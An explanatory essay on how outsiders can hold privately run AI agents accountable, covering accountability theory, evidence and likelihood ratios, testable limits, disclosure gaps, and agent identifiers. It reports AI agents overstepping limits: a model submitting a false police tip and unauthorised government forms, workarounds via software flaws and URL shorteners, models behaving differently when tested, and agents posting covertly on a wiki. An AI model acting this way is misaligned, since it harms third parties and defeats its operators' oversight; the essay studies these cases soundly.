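# Public accountability for AI agents that run on private systems

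## What accountability requires when an agent runs privately

An AI agent is an AI model given instructions, tools and permissions so that it can carry out tasks with limited supervision. A language model alone returns text when prompted, whereas an agent plans how to reach a goal and then takes the steps itself, such as filling in web forms, sending emails, moving money or running code. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, likens the language model to a copilot and the agent to an autopilot. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. According to the British government research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), most AI that consumers encountered until recently was a tool that supported decisions and left the action to the user.

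An agent's actions affect other people's websites, accounts and money, but its code, instructions and records usually stay with whoever runs it. Public accountability concerns how people without access to this material can learn what the agent did, judge whether it stayed within the limits its owner announced, and get an answer when it failed.

### Operators, outsiders and a refund agent

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The operator is the organisation or person that runs a particular agent and sets its task and permissions. One company may be both, but often it is not. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the operator the "deployer" and gives the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's systems into its own products without having developed GPT-4. An outsider is anyone without access to the agent's code, infrastructure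 or internal records. An affected party is an outsider whom, or whose systems, the agent acts on.

Suppose, for example, that a shop runs a refund agent. The agent reads each customer's request, looks up the order, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. It handles 50,000 requests a month. The shop's only published limit is that the agent makes no refund above £200 without a person's approval. The shop rents the underlying model from a developer. The shop's customers are affected parties, and so is anyone else whose account the agent touches.

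The shop is invented, but its use of an agent is ordinary enough that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British consumer and competition regulator, uses a refund agent as an example in its guidance for businesses.

Such an agent's code, weights, system prompt and action record are usually private. The code connects the model to the order database and the payment system. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what the model produces. The system prompt is the set of instructions the model receives before every request. The action record is the log of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and approvals.

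There are legitimate reasons to keep all four private. The developer's weights and the shop's prompts cost money to produce, and a rival could copy them, so both firms treat them as trade secrets. If the system prompt were published, people making false claims could also learn which signs of fraud the agent looks for. The action record contains customers' names, addresses, purchases and complaints. Chan and colleagues note that an operator can in principle access the agent's inputs because it runs the system, but may choose not to collect or store them out of respect for users' privacy. That choice protects customers, but it also means losing evidence that a customer might later want.

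None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. Customers' privacy is a reason to withhold their messages, but hardly a reason to withhold the number of refunds above £200. Fraud rules need to be secret because they lose their value once fraudsters can read them, but that reason doesn't apply to approval limits. An argument against publishing a record may also have little force against showing it to an auditor under a duty of confidence.

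### Accountability as a relation

In politics, "accountability" is often little more than a term of praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens describes this use as treating accountability as a virtue of well-behaved officials and organisations. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an institutional arrangement through which someone can hold an actor to account. The second sense is more useful here because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

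Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor is obliged to explain its conduct and justify it, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. The definition can be applied to AI agents with little difficulty, although Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The obligation may be formal or informal, and an actor can also take it on voluntarily, for example by commissioning an audit of itself.

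Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of sanctions is essential, arguing that without it the actor is merely providing information, with no commitment attached. He prefers the wider word "consequences", however, because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because bad publicity can end a career without any court. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

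Suppose the refund shop publishes a page every month saying that it handled 50,000 requests and gave no refund above £200 without approval. This transparency is better than silence, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense. The shop addresses the page to nobody in particular, has no duty to publish it, and is free to stop next month. Readers who doubt the figures have nowhere to send questions, and the shop faces no consequences if the figures are false.

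Suppose instead that a regulator asks for a list of all refunds above £200 with the name of the employee who approved each one. The shop has to reply. Officials notice that eleven entries have no name and ask why. They can reject the explanation, and the shop may face consequences. The published page could still be useful, since it gave the regulator a claim to check. Bovens likewise treats openness as a prerequisite that supplies forums with information but does not in itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

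The approval step is a control inside the shop that operates before the money leaves, so it is not accountability either. Accountability in this narrow sense begins afterward, when someone else can ask whether the employee really approved the payment.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a British business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance also tells businesses not to overstate what an AI agent can or cannot do, so a false claim about the £200 limit might well fall under it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers. The CMA has begun to use these powers, though not yet in a case about agents. In April 2026, Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026) reported the CMA's first infringement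 decision under the new regime, a £4.2 million fine and substantial refunds over misleading pricing by the AA, the British motoring organisation.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, think that a single responsible actor is no longer an adequate model. They spread accountability along a supply chain of model developers, application developers and users, with auditors, benchmark designers and other assessors checking claims at each point. This conflicts less with the CMA's rule than it seems to. The rule settles who must answer to the customer, but Bovens's actor must also explain what happened, and the shop may be unable to explain why a rented model misread a return policy. For that, the shop needs documentation and contractual promises from the developer, roughly as Percy and d'Avila Garcez recommend. They also suggest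 that sufficiently autonomous agents will themselves need to be held accountable. It is hard to see what this would add in the refund case, where the agent has no money to pay a fine and no standing to lose.

Much legal writing on AI agents starts instead from the relation between a principal and an agent. Kolt draws on the economics of this relation and on the common law of agency, both of which concern someone who delegates a task and then struggles to know how the delegate is carrying it out. That describes the shop and its refund agent well, but not the customer, who delegated nothing. Bovens's scheme can include the customer because a forum need not be the actor's principal, and courts usually are not.

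### Trust, and what counts as evidence

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, that building trust is the wrong aim, though companies that deploy agents often give it as their goal. Trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, and misplaced trust is valuable mainly to people who dupe others. Her example was the fraudster Bernard Madoff, whose investors did not lack trust. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". On this view, trustworthiness comes first, meaning that the person or institution is in fact honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

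O'Neill points out that people usually need to judge a particular claim or commitment, not a whole profession or institution. For the refund agent, that is the £200 limit. Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Trustworthy Algorithms*, applied her argument to software and distinguished claims made by a system from claims made about it. The agent makes a claim of the first kind when it tells a customer that the return period has expired. The £200 limit is a claim about the agent, and a customer has much less information for judging that claim.

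O'Neill also explains that trustworthiness is hard to observe because untrustworthy people have to appear trustworthy, since a fraud that anyone can detect fails. A shop that ignored its own limit would publish the same reassuring page as a shop that kept to it. Other people's attitudes do not help much either. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record how people feel about a profession and do not show which doctors deserve trust. The refund shop might have excellent customer ratings, but the customers who gave them never saw an approval.

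The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if the agent keeps its limits, divided by the probability of the same observation if it does not:

LR = P(observation | agent keeps its limits) / P(observation | agent does not keep them)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the agent keeps its limits, and a ratio below 1 supports the opposite. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives the general rule, the law of likelihood, that evidence supports one of two incompatible hypotheses over the other if and only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and that the ratio measures how strongly. An observation with a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither claim, however often it is repeated. For example, if the agent pays a valid £30 claim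 correctly whether or not it respects the £200 limit, then 40,000 correct £30 refunds provide no evidence about whether it respects the limit.

An example with invented figures shows how the measure works. A customer claims £250. If the agent keeps to its limit, it passes the claim to an employee. Employees approve 80% of such claims, and one approval in a hundred takes less than three seconds. Under the rival hypothesis, the agent instantly pays one in ten such claims on its own and passes the rest to employees.

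| What the customer observes | Probability if the limit holds | Probability if the agent breaches it in 1 claim in 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop refuses the claim | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| The refund arrives | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| The refund arrives within three seconds | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.07 |

A £250 refund is very weak evidence that the agent breached its limit, because employees approve most such refunds anyway. The refund's timing is much stronger evidence. An agent that breaches its limit at this rate is about 13 times as likely to issue a refund within three seconds as one that keeps to it.

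The probability that the shop is keeping its word still depends on the odds one held beforehand, which one multiplies by the ratio. After the three-second refund, someone who started at nine to one in the shop's favour would end at about two to three, or a 40% chance that the limit holds.

The measure has an important weakness when applied to agents. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, objects that the measure's defenders usually restrict it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to the data, and that this confines the account to rather artificial cases. "The agent does not keep its limit" is not a simple hypothesis, because it covers both an agent that breaches every time and one that breaches once a year. If the rate in the example falls from one claim in ten to one in a thousand, the ratio for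 the three-second refund moves from 0.07 to 0.89, and the suspicious payment becomes nearly uninformative. A likelihood ratio for an agent therefore means little until someone specifies the kind and frequency of breach.

### Four vantage points

Different observers see different parts of an agent's activity, which limits what each can conclude. An affected party sees only one or a few cases. The customer, for example, has the messages and the amount and time of the payment, but cannot see whether an employee approved it. A company whose service the agent uses may see many more cases, but Chan and colleagues observe that it knows only the outputs relevant to its own service. The shop's payment provider sees the amount of every refund it processes, but none of the conversations behind them. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, labels that would let such a company identify the agent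 it is dealing with.

A tester is an outsider who chooses inputs to send the agent and judges its responses. Testers see no more of the shop's inner workings than customers do, but they can set up an informative case instead of waiting for one, and repeat it until weak evidence adds up. A tester of the refund agent would ignore £30 claims and make claims on either side of £200.

An investigator may be admitted because the operator agreed or because a court or regulator required it. Access varies, but it can include the action record, the system prompt and the code. The investigator can then match each payment above £200 with an approval. If the record is complete, a payment with no approval could not have happened while the limit held, so its ratio is zero. This test depends on a complete record, but the investigator sees only what the operator stored and chose or had to show. The public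 usually reads only the investigator's summary, and so must assess the investigator as well. According to a lecture text on trust at the University of Cambridge, there is no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians, and elaborate safeguards must in the end rest on trust somewhere.

Accountability systems are used both to give institutions a reason to behave well and to help everyone else decide whom to trust. O'Neill's lecture raises the further problem that evidence suited to the first use may not suit the second. An investigator can work with a log of 50,000 requests, but a customer cannot, just as few patients understand the consent forms that O'Neill describes hospitals having to give them.

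The operator sees the most, but its own conduct is also in question. It can read the outputs, the approvals and whatever inputs it has kept. It does not see the model's weights, which the developer holds. Percy and d'Avila Garcez note that developers revise frontier models without advance schedules and have only a weak understanding of the resulting capabilities and limitations. The agent might therefore change even when the operator has changed nothing.

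The number of exchanges also makes review difficult. The CMA advises that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review a refund agent's exchanges with consumers. Reading all 50,000 at two minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, the work of about ten full-time employees. Percy and d'Avila Garcez doubt that people are good at this sort of checking, and compare it to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. The shop will probably read a sample and infer the rest.

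## Stating limits so that a breach can be recognised

A stated limit is a published claim about what an agent will not do, or will do only under a named condition. A breach is an action that breaks a stated limit or goes beyond what the operator authorised. The refund shop's £200 rule is easy to understand and, given the right records, easy to check. Most of what companies publish about their agents is vaguer. When the wording is vague, a shop and a customer can agree on every fact about a refund and still disagree about whether it was a breach, and more evidence won't settle the disagreement.

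### Where companies publish limits

Developers set out their broadest limits in specifications of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that a model's behaviour might not always match it. Anthropic wrote it for general-access Claude models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so anyone who wants to hold an agent to the constitution needs to know which model the agent runs on.

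A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly describing how it tested the model and what it found. System cards are more useful for evidence of whether a model keeps to its limits than for finding out what those limits are. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards for GPT-6.2 cover tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions in realistic work environments or fail to follow the Model Spec.

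Usage policies mainly restrict customers. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* mention fraud and incitement to violence as risks its policy covers. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports a new rule, in force from 12 November 2026, against sustained and needless cruelty toward Anthropic's models. Such a usage policy might stop the refund shop from using its agent to cheat people, but a customer could not learn from it which claims the agent may pay.

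Permission lists come closest to the £200 rule. They set out which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never take. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes the list for Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that monitors a user's connected accounts and completes tasks while the user is away. Duet needs fresh approval for every payment and every account it creates. Even with approval, it may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account.

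### What holds a limit in place

The wording of a limit often doesn't show what would stop the agent from crossing it. The shop's sentence about £200 could describe a block in the payment system, how the model tends to behave, or a promise that the shop's managers intend to keep.

When permissions outside the model enforce a limit, other software checks each action and can block it, whatever the model produces. Duet protects sign-in details this way. Users type passwords into a form that sends them, encrypted, straight to the browser, and a separate service adds the sign-in tokens for connected apps, so the model never has access to either. Duet also handles approval requests outside the model, so instructions hidden in a web page cannot be used to answer them. The shop would have an enforced limit if its payment system rejected every refund above £200 that lacked an employee's approval code.

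A disposition is a tendency a model acquires in training, such as the tendency to follow written instructions. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share credentials, full card numbers or government identification numbers, even if a user asks. This instruction makes a breach less likely but not impossible, so Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that checks outgoing messages for sensitive information. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may miss some.

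Other limits are promises about the company's own conduct. Anthropic says that deleting a Duet account removes all stored information, but disconnecting an app does not erase what Duet's memory already holds. Even long testing of the agent might not show whether the company deletes the data. Promises that involve a third party are a little easier to check. For example, Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR among those that have tested its models, so a doubter can ask them.

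These differences affect how to interpret a single bad refund. Suppose the agent pays £250 without approval. If the payment system was supposed to make that impossible, either the control failed or someone switched it off, and the shop should be able to find out which. If the shop relied on the model's training, its engineers may not be surprised by one such payment in 50,000 requests, but it is still a breach because the shop published an absolute limit. An operator that relies on training would do better to publish the rate of breaches it expects, or at least to admit that some will happen.

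An enforced limit that depends on a person's approval can fail if that person stops checking the requests. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", since people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. If an employee approves a £250 refund in two seconds, the payment system will process it even though nobody has reviewed it.

### Making a vague limit testable

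Suppose the shop had published only "Our agent handles refunds responsibly." Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. The shop's sentence does not define the right thing for any input. The shop could fix the sentence by making six decisions.

The first is the event. "Handles" could refer to the agent's decision, its message to the customer or the payment itself. The best choice is the payment, specifically the moment when the agent instructs the payment provider to send money, because a payment leaves a dated record with another company.

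The shop should apply the £200 threshold to the total refunded on one order. If the threshold applied to each payment, an agent could refund £150 twice on the same £300 order without breaching the limit, which would defeat its purpose. The shop should also specify "more than £200", so that a refund of exactly £200 is clearly within the limit.

The shop then has to list its exceptions in advance, because customers have little reason to accept one announced only after a complaint. The obvious exception is employee approval, which the shop should define as a named employee approving the particular refund before payment, not in a batch at the end of the day. The shop may also want to refund recalled products automatically. If it doesn't list this exception, every recall will produce technical breaches, and customers will learn to ignore breach reports.

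A test of last month's agent is weak evidence about this month's if the system prompt, the tools or the model has changed since. The shop can give each combination of prompt, tools and model a version number and state whether the limit covers one version or all of them.

The limit also needs a start date, and the shop has to keep the old wording available when it changes the limit. Otherwise the shop could raise the threshold to £300 in April and judge a March payment by the new figure.

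Finally, the shop should work out who could observe a breach. Under the original rule almost nobody outside the shop could, because neither the customer nor the payment provider sees the approvals. If the shop sends an approval reference with every refund above £200, a customer who receives £250 and no reference has reason to complain. The rewritten limit might read:

> From 1 March 2027 until we publish a change, no version of our refund agent will instruct our payment provider to refund more than £200 in total on one order unless a named employee has first approved that refund. Refunds for recalled products are exempt. We will send the customer an approval reference with every refund that needs approval.

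A shop could still issue a false reference, so the new wording does not prove that anyone gave approval. But with this wording, the customer knows what to look for and an investigator knows what to ask for.

The new limit is more precise than "responsibly", but it doesn't cover rudeness, delay or the refusal of valid claims, as "responsibly" did. An agent that refused every customer would still comply with it. The shop therefore needs at least one more limit, on refusals, for instance that the agent will not reject a claim for faulty goods made within 30 days of delivery unless an employee has looked at it. Even with both limits, someone has to decide how many cases to test.

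### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents what the makers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found with the help of language models and checked against existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed either substantial public interest or a significant company behind it, and had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product usable without engineering expertise. The final list contained 12 chat applications with agentic tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

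The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, on matters such as approval requirements, monitoring, emergency stops and outside testing. Seven of them each coded particular categories of field across all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and corrections from the companies, but did not test how the agents behaved.

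The Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%). Developers evidently can document their products in detail, but tend not to do so for safety. Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. This matters because nearly all of them run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and a developer's tests of the underlying model may not cover the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent. For example, a model that gives sensible answers about refunds could still have access to a payment tool with the wrong settings.

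The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Companies may have had many reasons for not replying, but the low response means the gaps in the entries reflect what outsiders could find with little help from the companies.

In the coding scheme, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed the feature was absent. A "None found" entry therefore does not show that a developer ran no tests, let alone that its agent is dangerous.

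A developer's failure to publish test results can still be evidence that it does not test, depending on how often developers that do test publish their results. Suppose that 60% of them publish, and that developers that run no tests never publish any. The probability of seeing no results is then 0.4 for a developer that tests and 1 for one that does not. The likelihood ratio for testing is 0.4, so someone who began at even odds should now think it 29% likely that the developer tests. If only 10% publish, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls only to 47%. Four published evaluations among 30 agents could mean that few developers test their agents, or that many do but don't publish the results.

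The Index also leaves out most of the agents that the public will deal with. Its criteria exclude internal systems and agents built for a single domain, so the refund agent would not qualify, although the platform the shop built it on might. Small operators have less reason to publish limits than the large developers in the Index, and fewer people ask them to.

### Testing models against their own specifications

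Once a developer has published a specification, outsiders can test its models against it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI against three sets of published specifications. GPT-4.1 generated prompts aimed at particular statements in a specification. The tested models answered the prompts, and other language models judged whether each answer adhered to the statement, giving an explanation and a confidence score. A model's adherence score is the share of its answers that passed, averaged over three judges. The paper also compared newer and older models from the same developer against that developer's own specification.

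The method makes it practical to check a long document statement by statement, but its scores need careful reading, particularly for rare breaches. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers. In 1,000 answers containing one real breach, it would also report about 20 false ones, so someone would have to read the failures before accusing the developer. The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. This makes results easy to reproduce but yields only one answer per prompt, whereas a deployed agent may answer the same request differently on different days. The judges assessed written responses, so a good score does not show what a model would do with access to a payment system.

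Developers now run tests closer to that situation. OpenAI tests whether agents take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions, and tracks the results from one model to the next. It worries about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. In a recent study, it was surprised to find that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But they gave a poor estimate of how often a given model would ignore a warning, which is what a customer of the refund shop needs to know.

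### The false police tip

Even careful instructions can leave it unclear whether an agent has breached them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the submission, which claimed the writer had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The model left the name and contact fields empty, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

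Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on 9 October, has a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". There is some independent support for this judgement in one case, a false tip that Claude submitted on a Philadelphia crime website. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The broader assessment depends on Anthropic's own account. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that the company gave neither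 the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. By Anthropic's account, they did not prohibit submitting forms. The first four prohibitions clearly don't apply to the tip, so whether it broke the instructions depends on the meaning of "destructive". The tip wasn't destructive if the word only means deleting or damaging something, but it was if the word also covers a false lead in a murder case, which can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. The police department took the harm seriously, pointing out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Both readings are reasonable, and the instructions don't specify which one applies.

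Anthropic clearly thinks the model should not have sent the tip, so one could call it a breach because the operator never authorised it. But Anthropic wrote the instructions, ran the process and decided afterwards what it had meant to allow. This time Anthropic judged against itself, but another operator could use the same vagueness to excuse its agent.

A second case in the report is much clearer. A model submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to stop before submission. This breach can be recognised by checking whether the forms were submitted, without having to interpret a word like "destructive".

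It is hard to prevent incidents like the police tip by adding rules to the list. "Never submit a form" would stop an agent from looking up a library book, because many websites use forms for searches. "Never submit a form that a person will read" is better, but the agent often cannot know who will read it. Whoever wrote the list would also have had to foresee Anthropic's other categories, which include running commands on a server through a software flaw and using URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. A longer list also makes it more tempting to treat anything missing from it as permitted.

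General principles are meant to address this problem. "Do not give false information to anyone who might act on it" would have covered the police tip without mentioning forms, police or websites. It would also cover a false insurance claim or an invented restaurant review, which someone writing a list might have forgotten. A principle makes its reason clear, and a capable model can apply that reason to a situation nobody described in advance. This is presumably part of why Anthropic favours a constitution that sets out values as well as behaviour.

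Principles bring back the difficulty with "responsibly". Law has long faced the same choice. A speed limit is easy to enforce but permits some dangerous driving, while a duty to drive with reasonable care covers nearly everything but leaves people arguing about what is reasonable. As courts decide cases, drivers and insurers gradually learn what the duty requires. There is no comparable body of decisions for AI agents. Operators could provide a modest substitute by publishing worked examples with each principle, including borderline ones, before anything goes wrong. Testers could then use the examples as test cases, and a regulator could reject an interpretation that contradicted them.

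For actions that could do serious harm, it is safer to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Under such a rule, the refund agent could contact only the order database, the payment provider and the customer who made the claim, and an email to anyone else would be a breach whatever it contained. The rule is harder to apply to an agent meant to explore unfamiliar websites, since nobody can list the permitted actions in advance. Anthropic's immediate response was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

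## Tracing an action to whoever runs the agent

People can hold an agent to a stated limit only if they know who runs it. The refund shop's customers know because they contacted the shop. A website owner who finds thousands of strange edits usually doesn't know, so they have no published limit to compare the edits with and nobody to ask for an explanation. Operators can make their agents recognisable by attaching an identifier to the agents' actions. When they don't, outsiders have to infer the operator from whatever traces remain.

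### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label or cryptographic key that links an agent's actions to the agent or its operator. According to Chan and colleagues, its designer must decide which outputs will carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. The refund agent might add a notice to its chat messages, which every customer can read, and a code to its payments, which only the payment provider can read. The notice might show only that an AI agent is involved, while the code might identify a specific version of the shop's agent.

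EU law requires something like the notice. Article 50 of the AI Act obliges providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This would stop the shop from passing its agent off as an employee called Emma. The article doesn't require an identifier that leads to the operator, and it hardly applies to an agent that fetches pages from a web server with no person at the other end.

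Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could include the underlying model's test results and past incidents, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the names of the developer, operator and user. In their example, a regulator receives reports that an agent is running a financial scam, uses the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, and asks the operator to investigate or shut the agent down. The refund agent's card could state the £200 limit, so that the payment provider could query any larger refund that arrived without an approval reference.

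All this depends on the identifier being genuine. Websites now recognise most automated visitors by a line of text that the software sends to identify itself, or by the request's network address. Anyone can copy the text. Network addresses are harder to fake, but an agent on rented cloud servers uses the cloud company's addresses, which many other customers share.

### How a signed web request works

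The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a cryptographic replacement. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026 (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*), but it is running late. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the protocol as it stood on 1 September, when it was still a working draft.

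Suppose the refund agent visits a courier's website to check whether a customer's parcel has come back. The shop has already created a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website, at a location the standard reserves for it.

Before the agent contacts the courier, its software assembles a short message, *m*. The message contains the courier's domain name, the address of the shop's key directory, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the public key. The software then computes a signature, *s*:

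s = Sign(private key, m)

It attaches the signature to the request, along with the directory's address and a list of what the signature covers. The courier's server looks up the directory over an encrypted connection, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and picks out the key with the right fingerprint. It then runs a check:

Verify(public key, m, s) = true or false

The check succeeds only if nobody has altered the message and the signature came from the matching private key. The server can then record the visit under the address of the shop's directory. Because the directory is at the reserved location, whoever controls the shop's domain vouches for the keys in it. The protocol doesn't connect the domain to a company, so the courier still has to do that, perhaps through a contract or a company register.

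The key lookup can also fail because the directory is offline or doesn't contain the key. Meunier and Major advise websites to classify such a request as unverified rather than invalid, because a failed lookup is not evidence that the sender is malicious.

The working group covers only websites meant for people. It excludes the programming interfaces that software uses to exchange data with other software, and the refund agent would normally pay customers through one of these. The payment provider already knows which account the shop uses, so this exclusion is less of a problem.

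### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the directory signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can sign requests as easily as an honest shop can. A valid signature therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that an agent stays within its limits.

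Even the link between the agent and a particular action can be weak. A minimal signature covers the courier's domain but not the page requested or anything the agent typed into a form. Anyone who has seen the signature can attach it to another request to the same courier until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. If the courier's log shows a signed request to redirect a parcel, the shop could reply that its agent only asked where the parcel was. To settle such a dispute, the signature would also have to cover the page and a digest of the form's contents, which the draft allows but does not require.

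Operators also change their keys. An operator that suspects theft can remove a key from its directory, but websites with a saved copy of the directory will accept the key until they refresh that copy. Once the operator has removed an old key, an investigator can no longer look it up, so a courier that wants to rely on a signature a year later has to save a dated copy of the directory, and others have to trust the courier's copy.

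The operator can also remain pseudonymous. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. Websites could then recognise the agent each time it returned and limit how many pages it fetches, but they would not know whom to contact if it libelled somebody. The operator could abandon the domain after a complaint and register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

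*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes closing this gap by having a human principal cryptographically authorise the agent for a limited period. An outsider could then follow the agent's key to the person who delegated the task. But the proposal relies on identifiers that people already have, so it works only as well as the issuer's identity checks. Ramil and colleagues assume that an adversary can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. If nobody has checked who the principal is, the delegation only links one pseudonym to another.

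No settled standard exists for tracing an agent's action to whoever runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on.

### Reasons to leave requests unsigned

Signing is voluntary. An operator has reason to sign if websites give recognised agents better access, or if it worries about impostors using its name. An operator that expects complaints has good reason not to, because signing would let a website block its agent with a single rule. As a result, the agents that outsiders most need to identify are among the least likely to carry an identifier.

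Websites could refuse unsigned requests, but that would shut out human visitors too, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a compromise in which a site looks for behaviour typical of bots, such as requests in quick succession or an attempt to download the whole site, and asks only those visitors to authenticate. This might suit a large shop, but a small wiki with one volunteer moderator is unlikely to set it up.

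Meunier and Major warn against inferring anything from a missing signature. They are right for now, because most requests are unsigned, whoever sends them. If nearly every reputable operator signed its requests, a visitor that behaved like a bot and didn't sign would look more suspicious than it does now.

A conscientious operator's software signs the agent requests that pass through it. But if an agent breaches its limits by a route the operator never intended, the request may arrive unsigned or appear to come from another company's service.

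Some people object to identifiers on privacy grounds. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents handle much of a person's business, information about the agents is also information about the person, and governments or operators could use it for surveillance. Meunier and Major recommend that keys represent a company or a role, never an individual. This protects the refund shop's employees well enough but does little for someone who runs a personal agent under their own domain.

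Rescorla and Barnes also worry that websites would use identities to discriminate against particular bots. In their alternative, an organisation called an anchor endorses operators that meet some policy, such as being a registered company. The operator's agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agent holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The website can limit how many requests the agent makes, but cannot tell which vetted agent it is or link one visit to the next.

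This design limits accountability. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system does not support auditing a bot's behaviour or blocking a named bot. The anchor also could not identify a misbehaving agent later, because the cryptography prevents it from matching a visit to the endorsement it issued. This seems acceptable for an agent that reads news articles, but it is a poor arrangement for one that moves money or publishes claims about people, because someone may have a legitimate grievance. For stored records of agents' activity, Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identities only when there is a compelling need, possibly with the approval of an independent adjudicator. The same rule could apply to identifiers, but only if somebody keeps the information needed to reveal the identities behind them.

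### The agents on a German wiki

The best-documented attempt to identify an operator without identifiers began in late August 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, were looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity and found it on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had been almost dormant for a decade. In a report released on 4 September, they described about 18,000 posts by AI agents on this and other public sites. The agents were exchanging answers, links and advice on timed web-research tasks.

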